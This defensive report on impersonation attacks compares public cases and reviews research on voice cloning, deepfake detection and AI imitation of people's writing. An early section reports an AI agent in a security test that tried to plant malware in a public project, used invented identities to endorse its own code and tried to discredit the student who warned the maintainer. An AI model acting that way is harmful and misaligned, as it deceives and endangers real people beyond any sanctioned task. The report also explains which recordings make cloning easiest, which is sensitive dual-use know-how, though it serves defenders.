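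In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI models had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during its tests. AISI was testing whether the models could solve cybersecurity challenges, and had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, ten of which involved such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

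In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and opened an account to submit the code. When the maintainer didn't accept it, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent developer and endorse its own submission, according to SecurityBrief UK. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent then tried to discredit him from a separate account. The maintainer refused the code.

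The published accounts suggest that these names were invented. AISI described "multiple fake identities", ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) described false ones, and neither identified any as belonging to a real person. On that evidence, the agent deceived people without impersonating any real person.

The case is still relevant because the agent came up with the trick used on the Arup employee, a second voice that only seems independent. Studying maintainers and then inventing a supporter is close to studying them and impersonating a colleague. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that AISI had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity aimed at a real person. AISI cautioned that its test settings had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

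### The cases side by side

| Case | Identity borrowed | Traces apparently used | Channel | Request | Result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI notices, 2023–2025 | Senior federal and state officials, members of Congress | Names, photographs, current events, sometimes voices | Text, then encrypted app | Codes, documents, money, introductions | Impostors got into some accounts | Varied |
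| Wiles, 2025 | White House chief of staff | Contacts from her phone, perhaps her voice | Texts and calls | Pardon list, cash | No known loss | Odd questions, a request for money |
| Rubio, 2025 | Secretary of State | Voice, writing style | Signal, text | Further contact | Failed, according to officials | Not public |
| Moolenaar, 2025 | Committee chair | Name, committee business | Email | Comments on a bill | Unknown | Recipients phoned his staff |
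| TA419, 2026 | Anthropic employee, former official, economist | Names, job titles, current debates | Email | An opinion, then a sign-in | Unknown | One recipient asked colleagues |
| AI company phishing, 2024 | None | Names of staff | Email | Help with a problem | No known loss | Email defences, at OpenAI |
| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Public video | Message, then video call | Secret payments | About $25 million lost | Nothing, until the employee contacted head office |
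| Crosetto, 2025 | Defence minister and his staff | Voice, recent news | Phone | Secret ransom | Nearly €1 million sent, then frozen | A target contacted him; police froze the money |
| AISI tests, 2026 | None known | Public details of maintainers | Software-sharing site, email | Approval of code | Failed | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal |

### Who the impostors were and what they needed

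The people behind these cases are roughly either criminals seeking money or spies seeking information, though several have not been publicly identified. A fraudster tends to make the damaging request within hours or days, and the request looks unusual, while a spy may carry on a long correspondence in which no single message looks wrong. Journalists and scholars question strangers as part of their work, and Paul Hastings, a law firm, notes that Iranian groups have posed as both to reach foreign-policy specialists, sometimes using several characters in one conversation. It also notes that a North Korean group has posed as reporters seeking comment.

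In most of the cases the first request was small, such as a reply, an opinion or a move to another app. The list of requests in the worked example began with ones that do harm when granted, so it would have missed these openings. A request to continue the conversation somewhere else deserves its own row, because it takes the recipient away from the employer's filters and records and gives the impostor an innocent explanation for an unfamiliar account.

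The impostors rarely needed to collect much information. For the Moolenaar and TA419 emails, a name, a job title and a plausible topic would have been enough. The voice calls needed some recorded speech, which is plentiful for ministers. Only Arup's fraudsters are known to have needed a likeness to overcome a recipient's doubts, though the Italian callers may have as well. Defenders who think mainly about cloned voices will therefore prepare for the more striking cases and neglect plain emails.

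Attackers used to be limited in how many people they could approach carefully, because choosing targets and writing to each one took work, but that limit is weakening. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described a hacker with apparent links to Russian espionage who had used AI to automate much of his work, including phishing. His targets included people connected to US foreign policy. TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people, choosing a topic to suit each one. With that kind of automation, a group could do the same for hundreds.

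The impostors' prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than the quality of their imitations. They needed the private numbers of foreign ministers and Italian industrialists. In the Wiles case the numbers apparently came from her own phone, and the FBI's account of the authentication codes shows how impostors can gather more. A search of the public web won't find contact lists, and other people hold some of the information in them. Planners should assume that some impostors already have the numbers of people on their list, and that a message to a private phone is not evidence that the sender is a legitimate contact.

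Most of the recipients were outside the impersonated person's organisation. Criminals also target insiders, especially at help desks, but of the impersonations in the table, only Arup's clearly succeeded against a colleague. This limits what an employer can do by changing its own procedures. The State Department can require its staff to call back before acting on a voicemail from the secretary, but it cannot require that of another country's foreign minister. It can, however, tell such contacts beforehand how the secretary will and won't approach them.

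### Attempts that never come to light

The results in the table are not good evidence that impersonation usually fails. The table can include only cases that came to someone's attention, and whether a case does depends partly on how it ended.

A table that mixes espionage and fraud cannot give a reliable success rate for either, because reporting can distort the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spies make 100 attempts and ten succeed. If recipients notice and report half of the failures but only one of the successes, the public record will contain 45 failures and one success, a rate of about 2 percent instead of the true 10. Now suppose that fraudsters also make 100 attempts and ten succeed. Missing money is hard to overlook, so perhaps nine of the ten successes come to light. If half of the failures are again reported, the record will contain 45 failures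 and nine successes, a rate of about 17 percent.

The "what stopped it" column similarly overrepresents alert people, because they are the ones who report. Engler noticed that something was off and could tell reporters about it. Anyone who noticed nothing would have had nothing to report, so his case can't show how often recipients notice. Companies may also be slow to admit a loss. Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud in February 2024, but the firm did not confirm that it was the victim until May. Foiled attempts are less embarrassing. In 2024, staff at the security company Wiz and the carmaker Ferrari foiled imitations of their chief executives, and both attempts soon became public.

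Impersonation can also go unreported long after it begins. The FBI's second notice dated the first messages more than a year earlier than its first notice had. Proofpoint's first public account of TA419 came about 18 months after the earliest activity it described. The lack of any reported impersonation of a given laboratory's staff is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

An organisation can easily improve its own part of the record of impersonation attempts. Moolenaar's committee and Parker both learned about the messages from recipients, and the committee heard because its staff were easy to telephone. A laboratory could publish an address where outsiders can ask whether a message from one of its employees is genuine, and keep a log of the questions. Some of the messages would turn out to be genuine, but the log would also include impersonation attempts in which nobody lost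 anything.

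## Judging what voice and video recordings give away

Adversaries can usually collect recordings, since anyone can download a speech. For recordings, the third OPSEC step, vulnerability analysis, is therefore mostly a matter of judging whether an impostor could use them to sound enough like the speaker for a recipient to grant a request. That depends on the cloning software, the recording, and the person or system listening.

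### How a recording becomes a voice clone

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes voice cloning as a chain of programs. A *speaker encoder* converts the reference recording into an embedding, a list of often only a few hundred numbers that ideally captures how the person sounds but not what they said. An *acoustic model* uses the embedding to work out how a written text would sound in that voice, and a *vocoder* turns the result into audio. Some newer systems also use the recording itself when generating speech, so they can imitate details that the embedding leaves out.

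The reference recording can be short because the system has already learned how speech works from recordings of other people, so it only needs to show how the target differs from them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (text-to-speech), trained part of their system on about 50,000 hours of recordings.

To score a clone, researchers put it and a real recording of the person through an encoder and compare the two embeddings, a and b. The usual score for speaker similarity is the cosine similarity:

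cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. With embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

Scores from different encoders are not comparable. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues ran one set of clones through three encoders and got average similarities of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.94. A defender can learn from how scores change within a study, but not from comparing a 0.6 in one paper with a 0.9 in another.

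Software can also use the score to decide whether a caller is who they claim to be, which is known as *speaker verification*. It accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine callers. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine callers rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. At an equal error rate of 2 percent, the software rejects 2 percent of genuine callers and accepts 2 percent of impostors.

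### How much speech is enough

Voice clones improve as the reference recording gets longer, but several studies from 2026 disagree about where the improvement stops. Mikheev and colleagues saw similarity level off at about 4 seconds. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, where listeners rated similarity, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the point at 6 to 8 seconds. In *Alania-2*, a company's report on the Turkish system it sells, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) got the best results from 20 to 30 seconds. Their similarity score rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67, but they tested only four speakers.

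Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS*, cloned 30 people from excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds. Average similarity rose with each doubling, from 0.378 to 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569, but the gain per extra second fell from about 0.023 between 3 and 6 seconds to about 0.004 between 12 and 24 seconds. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, found that length had no consistent effect and that the quality and continuity of the recording mattered more.

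Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the systems. Mikheev and colleagues trained theirs on reference recordings of 1.2 to 4 seconds, so it wasn't trained to use longer ones. The Turkish system did worse with longer recordings, and at 60 seconds its speech was so garbled that a transcription program got nearly half the characters wrong. Ma and colleagues' system compresses a recording of any length into eight lists of numbers, and it kept benefiting from more speech. A levelling-off point therefore describes one system in one year rather than a fixed property of human voices, and a later system may make better use of the same recording.

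Some researchers compare a clone with the recording they made it from, so the clone can score well partly by copying the microphone's sound and the speaker's mood that day. Ma and colleagues used a separate recording of the same person, which is closer to how a recipient compares a caller with a remembered voice.

The most important distinction is between how a voice sounds and how a person uses it. Chen and colleagues tested one system with between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of speech from each of 37 people. With more speech, similarity in the sound of the voice stayed roughly flat, but speaking rate, emphasis and intonation moved closer to the real person's, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 minutes of speech. Listeners also rated how closely the delivery of English clones matched the real person's on a five-point scale. Clones made from 10 minutes of speech scored 3.53, and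 those from an ordinary system given 10 seconds scored 3.13. The two systems had different training, so the extra speech may not explain the whole gap.

These results suggest that deleting recordings is nearly useless for someone who has many of them. If the energy minister from the worked example has 40 hours of speech online and her staff remove 99 percent of it, the remaining 24 minutes still exceed every levelling-off point in these studies, including the 10 minutes for rhythm and intonation.

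The infrastructure engineer, by contrast, has only one recorded conference talk. It contains more than enough speech to clone his voice, but if nobody has copied it, deleting it leaves none. However, a question he asked from the audience at someone else's event could supply 10 seconds of speech, and his voicemail greeting may last longer than 4 seconds. Deletion only helps if it removes nearly all of a person's recorded speech, and few people whose work involves speaking can do that.

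### Which recordings matter most

A recording's clarity is a better guide than its length to how useful it is for cloning a voice. In Saygili and colleagues' tests, background noise 12 decibels below the speech made the system skip between 29 and 49 percent of the words. Purwar and Choudhary found that adapting a model to one speaker could also amplify the noise and recording flaws in that speaker's material. Cleaning up a poor recording only partly helps. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) reports that cleanup made the clones sound better but less like the speaker.

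Voice cloning is sensitive to noise, so a minute from a studio interview probably exposes a minister more than an hour recorded from the back of a town hall. But the studio interview is also the recording her press office would least like to lose. Some people add protective noise to recordings before publishing them to make the voice harder to clone.

A cloned voice also copies how the speaker was talking in the reference recording. Ma and colleagues generated new sentences from existing recordings in which each person read the same passage normally, fast, slowly and in a high pitch. Fast readings produced speech 7 percent shorter, slow readings produced speech 13 percent longer, and high-pitched readings raised the pitch by about six semitones, or half an octave. A voice cloned only from a minister's conference speeches is therefore likely to sound as if she is giving a speech. A relaxed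 podcast interview is closer to how she would sound on the phone to a colleague.

Accent may help defenders detect a cloned voice. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Their 67 listeners rated the clones of the accented speakers as less like the originals. The clones were also easier to understand than the real speakers, especially the accented ones, so a colleague who suddenly finds an engineer easier to understand may be hearing a clone. Encoder scores did not show a difference between the two groups once the researchers allowed for how much each person's real recordings vary. The study excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region, so it does not show how well people who share the accent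 would judge the clones.

### Two questions for a listener

Software produces similarity scores, but most recipients of cloned recordings are people. Researchers have asked people both whether two clips are of the same person and whether a clip is AI-made. These questions are easy to confuse, but a clone can sound human without sounding like the official it imitates.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both questions with clones of 220 people. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. Like most people answering a phone, they had no warning that a voice might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same person, they said "same" about 80 percent of the time. In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real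 or AI-generated. They recognised about 60 percent of the clones, where guessing would have given 50, and wrongly called about a third of the real voices AI-generated. They did somewhat better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

AI voices seem harder to tell from human ones when they follow a scam script. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 clips of fraudulent phone calls, half with human speakers and half with AI voices. The listeners were right only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the low accuracy may reflect those four voices more than people in general. The AI voices were also generic, so the study doesn't show whether a clone resembles its target.

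*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes a much larger test, an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech-generating systems. Accuracy on fakes was 71.2 percent, close to the 72.9 percent in a similar 2021 game, but only 61.3 percent for commercial systems. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The two games used different real recordings, which may account for part of the fall, but the 2026 players were clearly suspicious of genuine voices.

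That suspicion would be a problem at a help desk. Suppose one call in 1,000 comes from an impostor using a voice clone made by a commercial system. Staff who judged voices as these players did would suspect about 359 genuine callers and still have a 39 percent chance of believing the impostor. Real staff expect most callers to be genuine, so they would probably suspect fewer of them, but they would also miss more clones.

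Training helps only a little. Müller and Choong's players received immediate feedback on every answer, and their accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 study, found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

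### What counts as sounding like the same person

The largest study of the first question, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, November 2026), collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on pairs of clips involving 100 American public figures. The real clips came from interviews and podcasts. Listeners said "same person" for 59 percent of the pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of the same speaker.

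Listeners also misjudged real recordings, so the failure rate of about four in ten that this figure suggests may not all be due to flaws in the clones. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, made on different occasions, listeners said "same person" only 69 percent of the time. Real people sound different from one interview to the next, and strangers often mistake the difference for a change of speaker. When the clips came from two different people, listeners still said "same person" 26 percent of the time.

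A clone should therefore be judged on a scale from 26, the score for a different person, to 69, the score for the genuine one. Its score of 59 is about 77 percent of the way up that scale. Tang and Groh made each clone from a recording that also served as one of the real comparisons, so the remaining 10-point gap is a fair estimate of what cloning lost.

The same scale helps to reconcile the study with Barrington and colleagues' higher figure:

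| Pair of clips | Tang and Groh: average share answering "same" | Barrington and colleagues: median listener's share answering "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% | Not tested |
| Two real clips of one person | 69% | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 59% | 83% |
| Real clips of two people | 26% | 11% |

The speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study had recorded answers to a series of prompts for one dataset, so their real clips had much more in common than two interviews from different years. This made almost every judgment easier. The clones covered 72 of the 89 points between a different person and the genuine one, or about 81 percent. The two studies used different cloning systems, and one reports averages while the other reports medians, so 77 and 81 may be close partly by luck, but they are still much closer than 59 and 80.

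A foreign minister who knows the energy minister from television is in the same position as Tang and Groh's listeners. If he rejected every voice that did not quite match his memory, he would often hang up on the real energy minister. So he has to tolerate differences about as large as those a clone introduces, and a bad line or a supposed cold gives him another reason to.

Tang and Groh also found that encoder scores overstate how much clones sound like the real speaker. Among pairs with equally high similarity scores, listeners called a clone and a real recording the same person less often than they did two real recordings. The gains in the recording-length studies may therefore be smaller to human listeners than the scores suggest.

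### Listeners who know the person

About 78 percent of the judgments in Tang and Groh's study came from listeners who could not name the speaker. People recognise a familiar voice better across different recordings because they can draw on long-term memory instead of comparing two unfamiliar sounds. This familiarity should help the engineer's teammates, but not the help desk.

In October 2024, Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the security company Wiz, said that dozens of employees had received a voice message imitating him and asking for their credentials. The impostors had cloned his voice from a conference talk. Rappaport gets nervous when he speaks in public and sounds different on stage, so his staff noticed that the voice was not the one they heard at work, and the attempt failed.

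The clone of Rappaport's voice failed because the impostors made it from a recording of a talk, and an unguarded interview might have given them a better copy. Someone who knew him only from his talks would have heard the voice they expected. The voice was probably not the recipients' only clue, since they worked in security and the request was odd.

Familiarity could also work against a listener. People who know a colleague's voice well are used to recognising it when the colleague is tired, ill or on a bad connection, which might make them more forgiving of a clone. Studies of listeners who don't know the speaker cannot settle whether it does. Defenders can rely on familiarity somewhat more in an everyday phone call between teammates than in a 10-second voicemail.

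### Video calls

Video adds a face, which may make a call more convincing or give the recipient more to examine. The evidence on recorded clips is mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite one large study in which people spotted fabricated political speeches at least 80 percent of the time, and others in which people did only slightly better than guessing. In the study of political speeches, people judged more accurately with sound and picture than with sound alone, but the speakers were well-known politicians. Müller and Choong summarise 56 studies of all kinds of media, in which average accuracy was 55.5 percent.

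A live call differs from a clip in ways that help both the recipient and the impostor. The recipient can ask an unexpected question that the impostor must answer in real time. But the impostor chooses the camera angle and can blame a poor connection or end the call. In the Arup fraud, the extra faces on the screen seemed to make one another more convincing, an effect that tests of single clips would not capture.

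Combining a cloned voice with video is also getting simpler. Mikheev and colleagues added voice cloning to a model that generates video with a matching soundtrack, using one small extra component and a short period of further training. Their system produces finished clips, not live conversation. Defenders should count a video interview as both a voice sample and a likeness, and the recipient of a video call should not treat the caller's face as a second proof of identity alongside the voice.

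### Voice login

Some banks and devices use speaker verification in place of a password. The best software is very good at telling real people apart. Four of the models that Tang and Groh tested had equal error rates below 2 percent. But clones were labeled as the person they imitate, so accepting a clone counted as a correct answer. At that error rate, a model rejected fewer than 18 of the 900 same-speaker pairs, 400 of which involved clones. Even if every rejected pair involved a clone, the model accepted more than 95 percent of the clones. Human listeners rejected 41 percent of the clones.

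When a customer orders a high-quality voice clone, Saygili and colleagues' company uses speaker verification to check that the voice is the customer's own. The customer reads a random sentence aloud, and the software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. At a threshold of 0.45, it rejected 0.5 percent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 percent of those from other people. These rates come from 13 speakers and 84 genuine pairs, and the impostors were real people speaking in their own voices. The company's quick clones had an average similarity score of about 0.65, and its high-quality clones about 0.77. If the check uses the same scale, both would usually pass.

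The random sentence is meant to stop someone from playing back an old recording. It does not stop a clone, which can say anything, so the company blocks its own service from generating a sentence that a customer is about to read. It can't stop someone from generating that sentence with another service. The company's quick clones have no such check and require only the user's statement that the speaker has agreed.

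Raising the threshold would keep out more clones but also more customers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, argue that it is wrong to compare a voice to a fingerprint, because a person produces their voice afresh every time they speak. It changes with age, health, emotion and the microphone, and verification software that does well in some conditions can do much worse in others. US federal law nevertheless lists a "voice print" among unique biometric data. As early as 1944, researchers at Bell Laboratories warned in a classified report on identifying enemy radio operators that emotion, disguise and transmission could change how a speaker sounded.

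A system that accepts a voice should count as a recipient in the list of requests. It may be easier to fool than a colleague, because it doesn't check for suspicious circumstances, such as a minister calling at midnight.

### Detection software

Detection software looks for signs that a machine made the speech, whoever it sounds like. In Müller and Choong's game, their own detector was right 94.5 percent of the time, against 68.7 percent for people. Its accuracy fell to about 84 percent on two newer families of speech generator, including the language-model type that dominates freely available systems. Müller and Choong caution that detectors generalise poorly to generators they were not trained on.

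Detectors do much worse on real-world fakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. They used a standard measure, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, which is 50 percent for pure guessing. Scores were 48 percent lower for audio and 50 percent lower for video than in earlier laboratory tests, so a detector that had been almost perfect in the laboratory would be close to guessing. Those fakes are now two years old, and both detectors and generators have improved since.

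Even the laboratory figure would be awkward in daily use. If a detector wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of genuine calls, the help desk with 1,000 calls and one impostor would get about 55 false alarms. That is far fewer than the 359 its staff would raise by ear, but enough that they might start ignoring the warning. An alarm could still be useful if it only triggered a call back to a known number, since a false alarm would then delay a genuine caller by a few minutes.

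Barrington and colleagues note that most detectors work on finished recordings, not during a call. A recipient could run a detector on a voicemail, such as the ones left in Marco Rubio's name, before replying, but someone on a live call usually has to decide before any result comes back.

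## Judging what a person's writings give away

Software that detects fake voices can't help with a text message or an email, and most impostors in the public cases began with one of those. The recipient then has only a name and the message's wording to go on, and three things in the wording can persuade them. *Style* is how the person writes, including their punctuation, greetings and sentence length. *Stance* is what the person would say, given their opinions and priorities. *Private knowledge* is what only the person and the recipient know.

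Suppose the energy minister from the worked example sends this text to an ambassador:

> Morning Tom - still against the pipeline subsidy, sorry! Can you send me the list we talked about on Tuesday?

The message uses her usual greeting, she has opposed the subsidy for years, and she did talk to Tom about a list on Tuesday. Changing "against" to "in favour of" would make only the stance wrong, and changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" would make only the private knowledge wrong. If it read "Dear Ambassador, I remain opposed to the pipeline subsidy. Kindly forward the list we discussed on Tuesday", only the style would be wrong.

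Tom would probably forgive the formal version, since an aide or a writing assistant might have produced it. He might also forgive the wrong day as a slip. A sudden change of policy would surprise him more, but he might well reply to ask about it, which is what an impostor wants. The most damaging mistake would be to mention a list that he and the minister had never discussed, but an impostor could leave that sentence out.

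### Testing who wrote a text

Authorship verification compares a text with others that a person is known to have written, to decide whether that person wrote it too. Forensic linguists do this for the courts. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but the linguists who examined the emails saw that the two used them for different grammatical purposes.

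Software looks for similar habits. Some methods compare short runs of characters, or small words such as "of" and "but", which people use with little thought, whatever the topic. Others turn each text into an embedding, much as speaker verification does with a voice, and measure the distance between two texts with embeddings a and b as 1 − cos(a, b).

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated a distance measure on 2,144 people who had each written at least six Amazon reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The best threshold for separating same-author from different-author pairs was 0.26. To score an AI imitation, they measured its distance from the target's real reviews and counted anything below 0.26 as a success.

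Zeng and Nini instead scored texts with a log-likelihood ratio:

log [ P(result if the person wrote the text) / P(result if someone else did) ]

A positive score is evidence that the person wrote the text, a negative score is evidence that someone else did, and a score near zero is inconclusive. This suits a court better than a yes or no because it shows how strong the evidence is.

### Imitations that fail the software's test

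Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 reviewers who wrote most consistently. They gave six language models three reviews by each person, about 2,100 words, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. The software accepted between 0 and 2.5 percent of the imitations from five of the models. The average distance between these imitations and the target's own reviews ranged from 0.38 to 0.49, so they resembled the target less than another reviewer's writing typically did. The software accepted 32.5 percent of the sixth model's imitations, largely because that model copied whole sentences from the samples.

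Zeng and Nini got similar results with emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. A language model rewrote somebody else's text in each target's style, and six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, most firmly for tweets and least firmly for emails. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. This is probably because the model varied its wording more than real people, who repeat themselves.

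In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers. Their software accepted as the writer's own about 96 percent of the imitated emails, 95 to 97 percent of the news articles, 50 to 66 percent of the forum posts and about 20 percent of the blog posts. For emails, the samples raised the rate by only about 11 points, from about 85 percent for models that had seen no samples. Shared content probably explains most of the success with emails, because each model wrote from a summary of a real email and the software compared the result with that same email.

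Wang and colleagues found that giving a model ten writing samples instead of two made little difference, so deleting most of someone's posts would do little to protect their style. Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers were easier to copy, while having an unusual style made no clear difference. An executive who writes every email to the same pattern is therefore easier to imitate than one whose style varies. None of these tests included models released since early 2026, which may imitate people better.

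### Models trained on one person's writing

The models in those tests only read a few samples before writing. Training a model on a person's writing, which changes the model itself, produces much better imitations. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges compared AI imitations of established authors with imitations by writers who had creative-writing degrees. When the model had only read samples, expert judges thought the human imitation was closer to the author's style 72 percent of the time. After the model had trained on the author's books, that share fell to 19 percent. Among ordinary readers, it fell from 53 to 20 percent.

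Training also makes a model's text harder to detect. In the related *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a commercial detector caught 97 percent of the excerpts from models that had only been given samples, but 3 percent of those from trained models.

Few officials have published many books, but private messages can also serve as training material. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The best system trained on such messages passed as the person in 44 percent of chats, compared with 25 percent for the best system without that training. Training on 500 examples was enough to match the best system without it. Friends were suspicious enough that even the real people passed only 71 percent of the time.

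The systems imitated 12 people who had provided their own message histories. The result is therefore a warning about stolen messages, but it doesn't show that a minister's speeches would work as well.

### Friends and strangers

Most of these human judges either knew the target only from books or had been told to look out for an AI. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several imitations of one volunteer, built from ten years of private messages, on five strangers who had read a basic profile and on seven of the volunteer's friends. The strangers ranked replies from one of the imitations above the volunteer's real ones, while the friends most often chose the real replies.

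The same experiment supports treating style and opinions separately. Training captured the volunteer's casual tone, while looking up old messages did more to reproduce his or her opinions. Combining the two methods worked best.

In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a player chatted live by text with a friend and someone imitating that friend, and had to say which was which. In groups where everyone knew each other well, players chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than chance.

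The researchers then built an AI imitation of one of themselves from ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends chose the AI over another friend who was imitating him, and in 7 of 20 they chose it over the man himself. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance. The language model has since been retired.

The friends' reasons are more informative than the scores. They noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and a reluctance to argue back. One recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had gone for a bachelor party. The AI had the same chance to mention the trip but didn't. The rules protected the impostors by barring personal questions unrelated to the topic. But the players also knew that somebody was pretending, a warning that an ambassador reading a text between meetings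 doesn't have.

### Predicting what someone would say

The largest tests of stance come from attempts to simulate people for social science. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered a long social survey, and answered it again two weeks later. A language model then read each person's interview and predicted their answers. A 2026 revision, which used a much newer model, gives these results:

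| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves, so the person's own consistency, shown in the last row, is a sensible benchmark. Dividing by it can mislead, because the interview-based model scores 87 percent of the benchmark but always choosing the most common answer already scores 75 percent. Measured from the most common answer, the interview covers about half of the distance to the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together cover two-thirds.

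Park and colleagues also replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries that removed the participants' own wording, and accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. When they deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy was still 67.1 percent. A person's views can therefore be recovered from edited or incomplete text, so a press office that rewrites everything a minister says may hide her style but not her views. An imitator does not need a special interview either, since *InterviewSim* (2026) describes simulations of real people built from interviews that are already public.

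A tougher test of these simulations, often called digital twins, was more disappointing. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as

1 − (average difference between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only basic facts such as age, income and politics averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629.

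Correlation instead measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. For example, if one person answers 2 and another answers 4, twins that answer 3 and 5 are in the right order, though both answers are wrong. The 500 questions raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlations were lower on political questions, where a minister's imitator would most need to be right.

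Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap. In Park and colleagues' revision, simulations with the richest information agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation, unlike Peng and colleagues' twins. But interviews still did not improve predictions of how people behaved in games played for real money. What people say about themselves seems to predict their opinions better than it predicts their choices.

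### What the scores mean for a colleague

Neither of these studies showed the predicted answers to anyone who knew the participant. A colleague would notice whether one message surprised him rather than check 150 survey answers, and an average score can't predict whether it will. A simulation that was right 95 percent of the time could still be wrong about the project that the infrastructure engineer and his teammate argued over yesterday, while one that was right 60 percent of the time could succeed by avoiding the subject.

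An impersonator may have little to predict about a politician, because her positions are on the record. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) asked a cross-section of the British public to judge AI answers to questions from a broadcast debate programme, and concluded that the models could impersonate the people who had appeared on it. The judges were members of the public rather than colleagues of the people impersonated, but many people outside a politician's office who might receive a fake message know her no better.

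Scores from authorship software have the opposite weakness of setting the standard too high. Gupta and Ishihara warn that it may take much less to deceive a person than to deceive the software. The software compares hundreds of words with known samples, whereas Debbie Starbuck's family and friends were reading emails they had no reason to doubt.

### Speeches, posts, code reviews and leaked email

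How much a text gives away depends on who wrote it and for whom. The table is a rough guide.

| Kind of writing | Whose words | Style | Stance | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches and articles | Often a speechwriter's or press officer's | Little of how the person writes to colleagues | A great deal | Almost none |
| Social media posts | The person's or their staff's | A fair amount, if they write their own | A great deal | Some |
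| Public code reviews | Usually the engineer's own | A great deal of how they write at work | Technical preferences | Some, such as colleagues' names and old disagreements |
| Leaked email | Usually the person's own | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |

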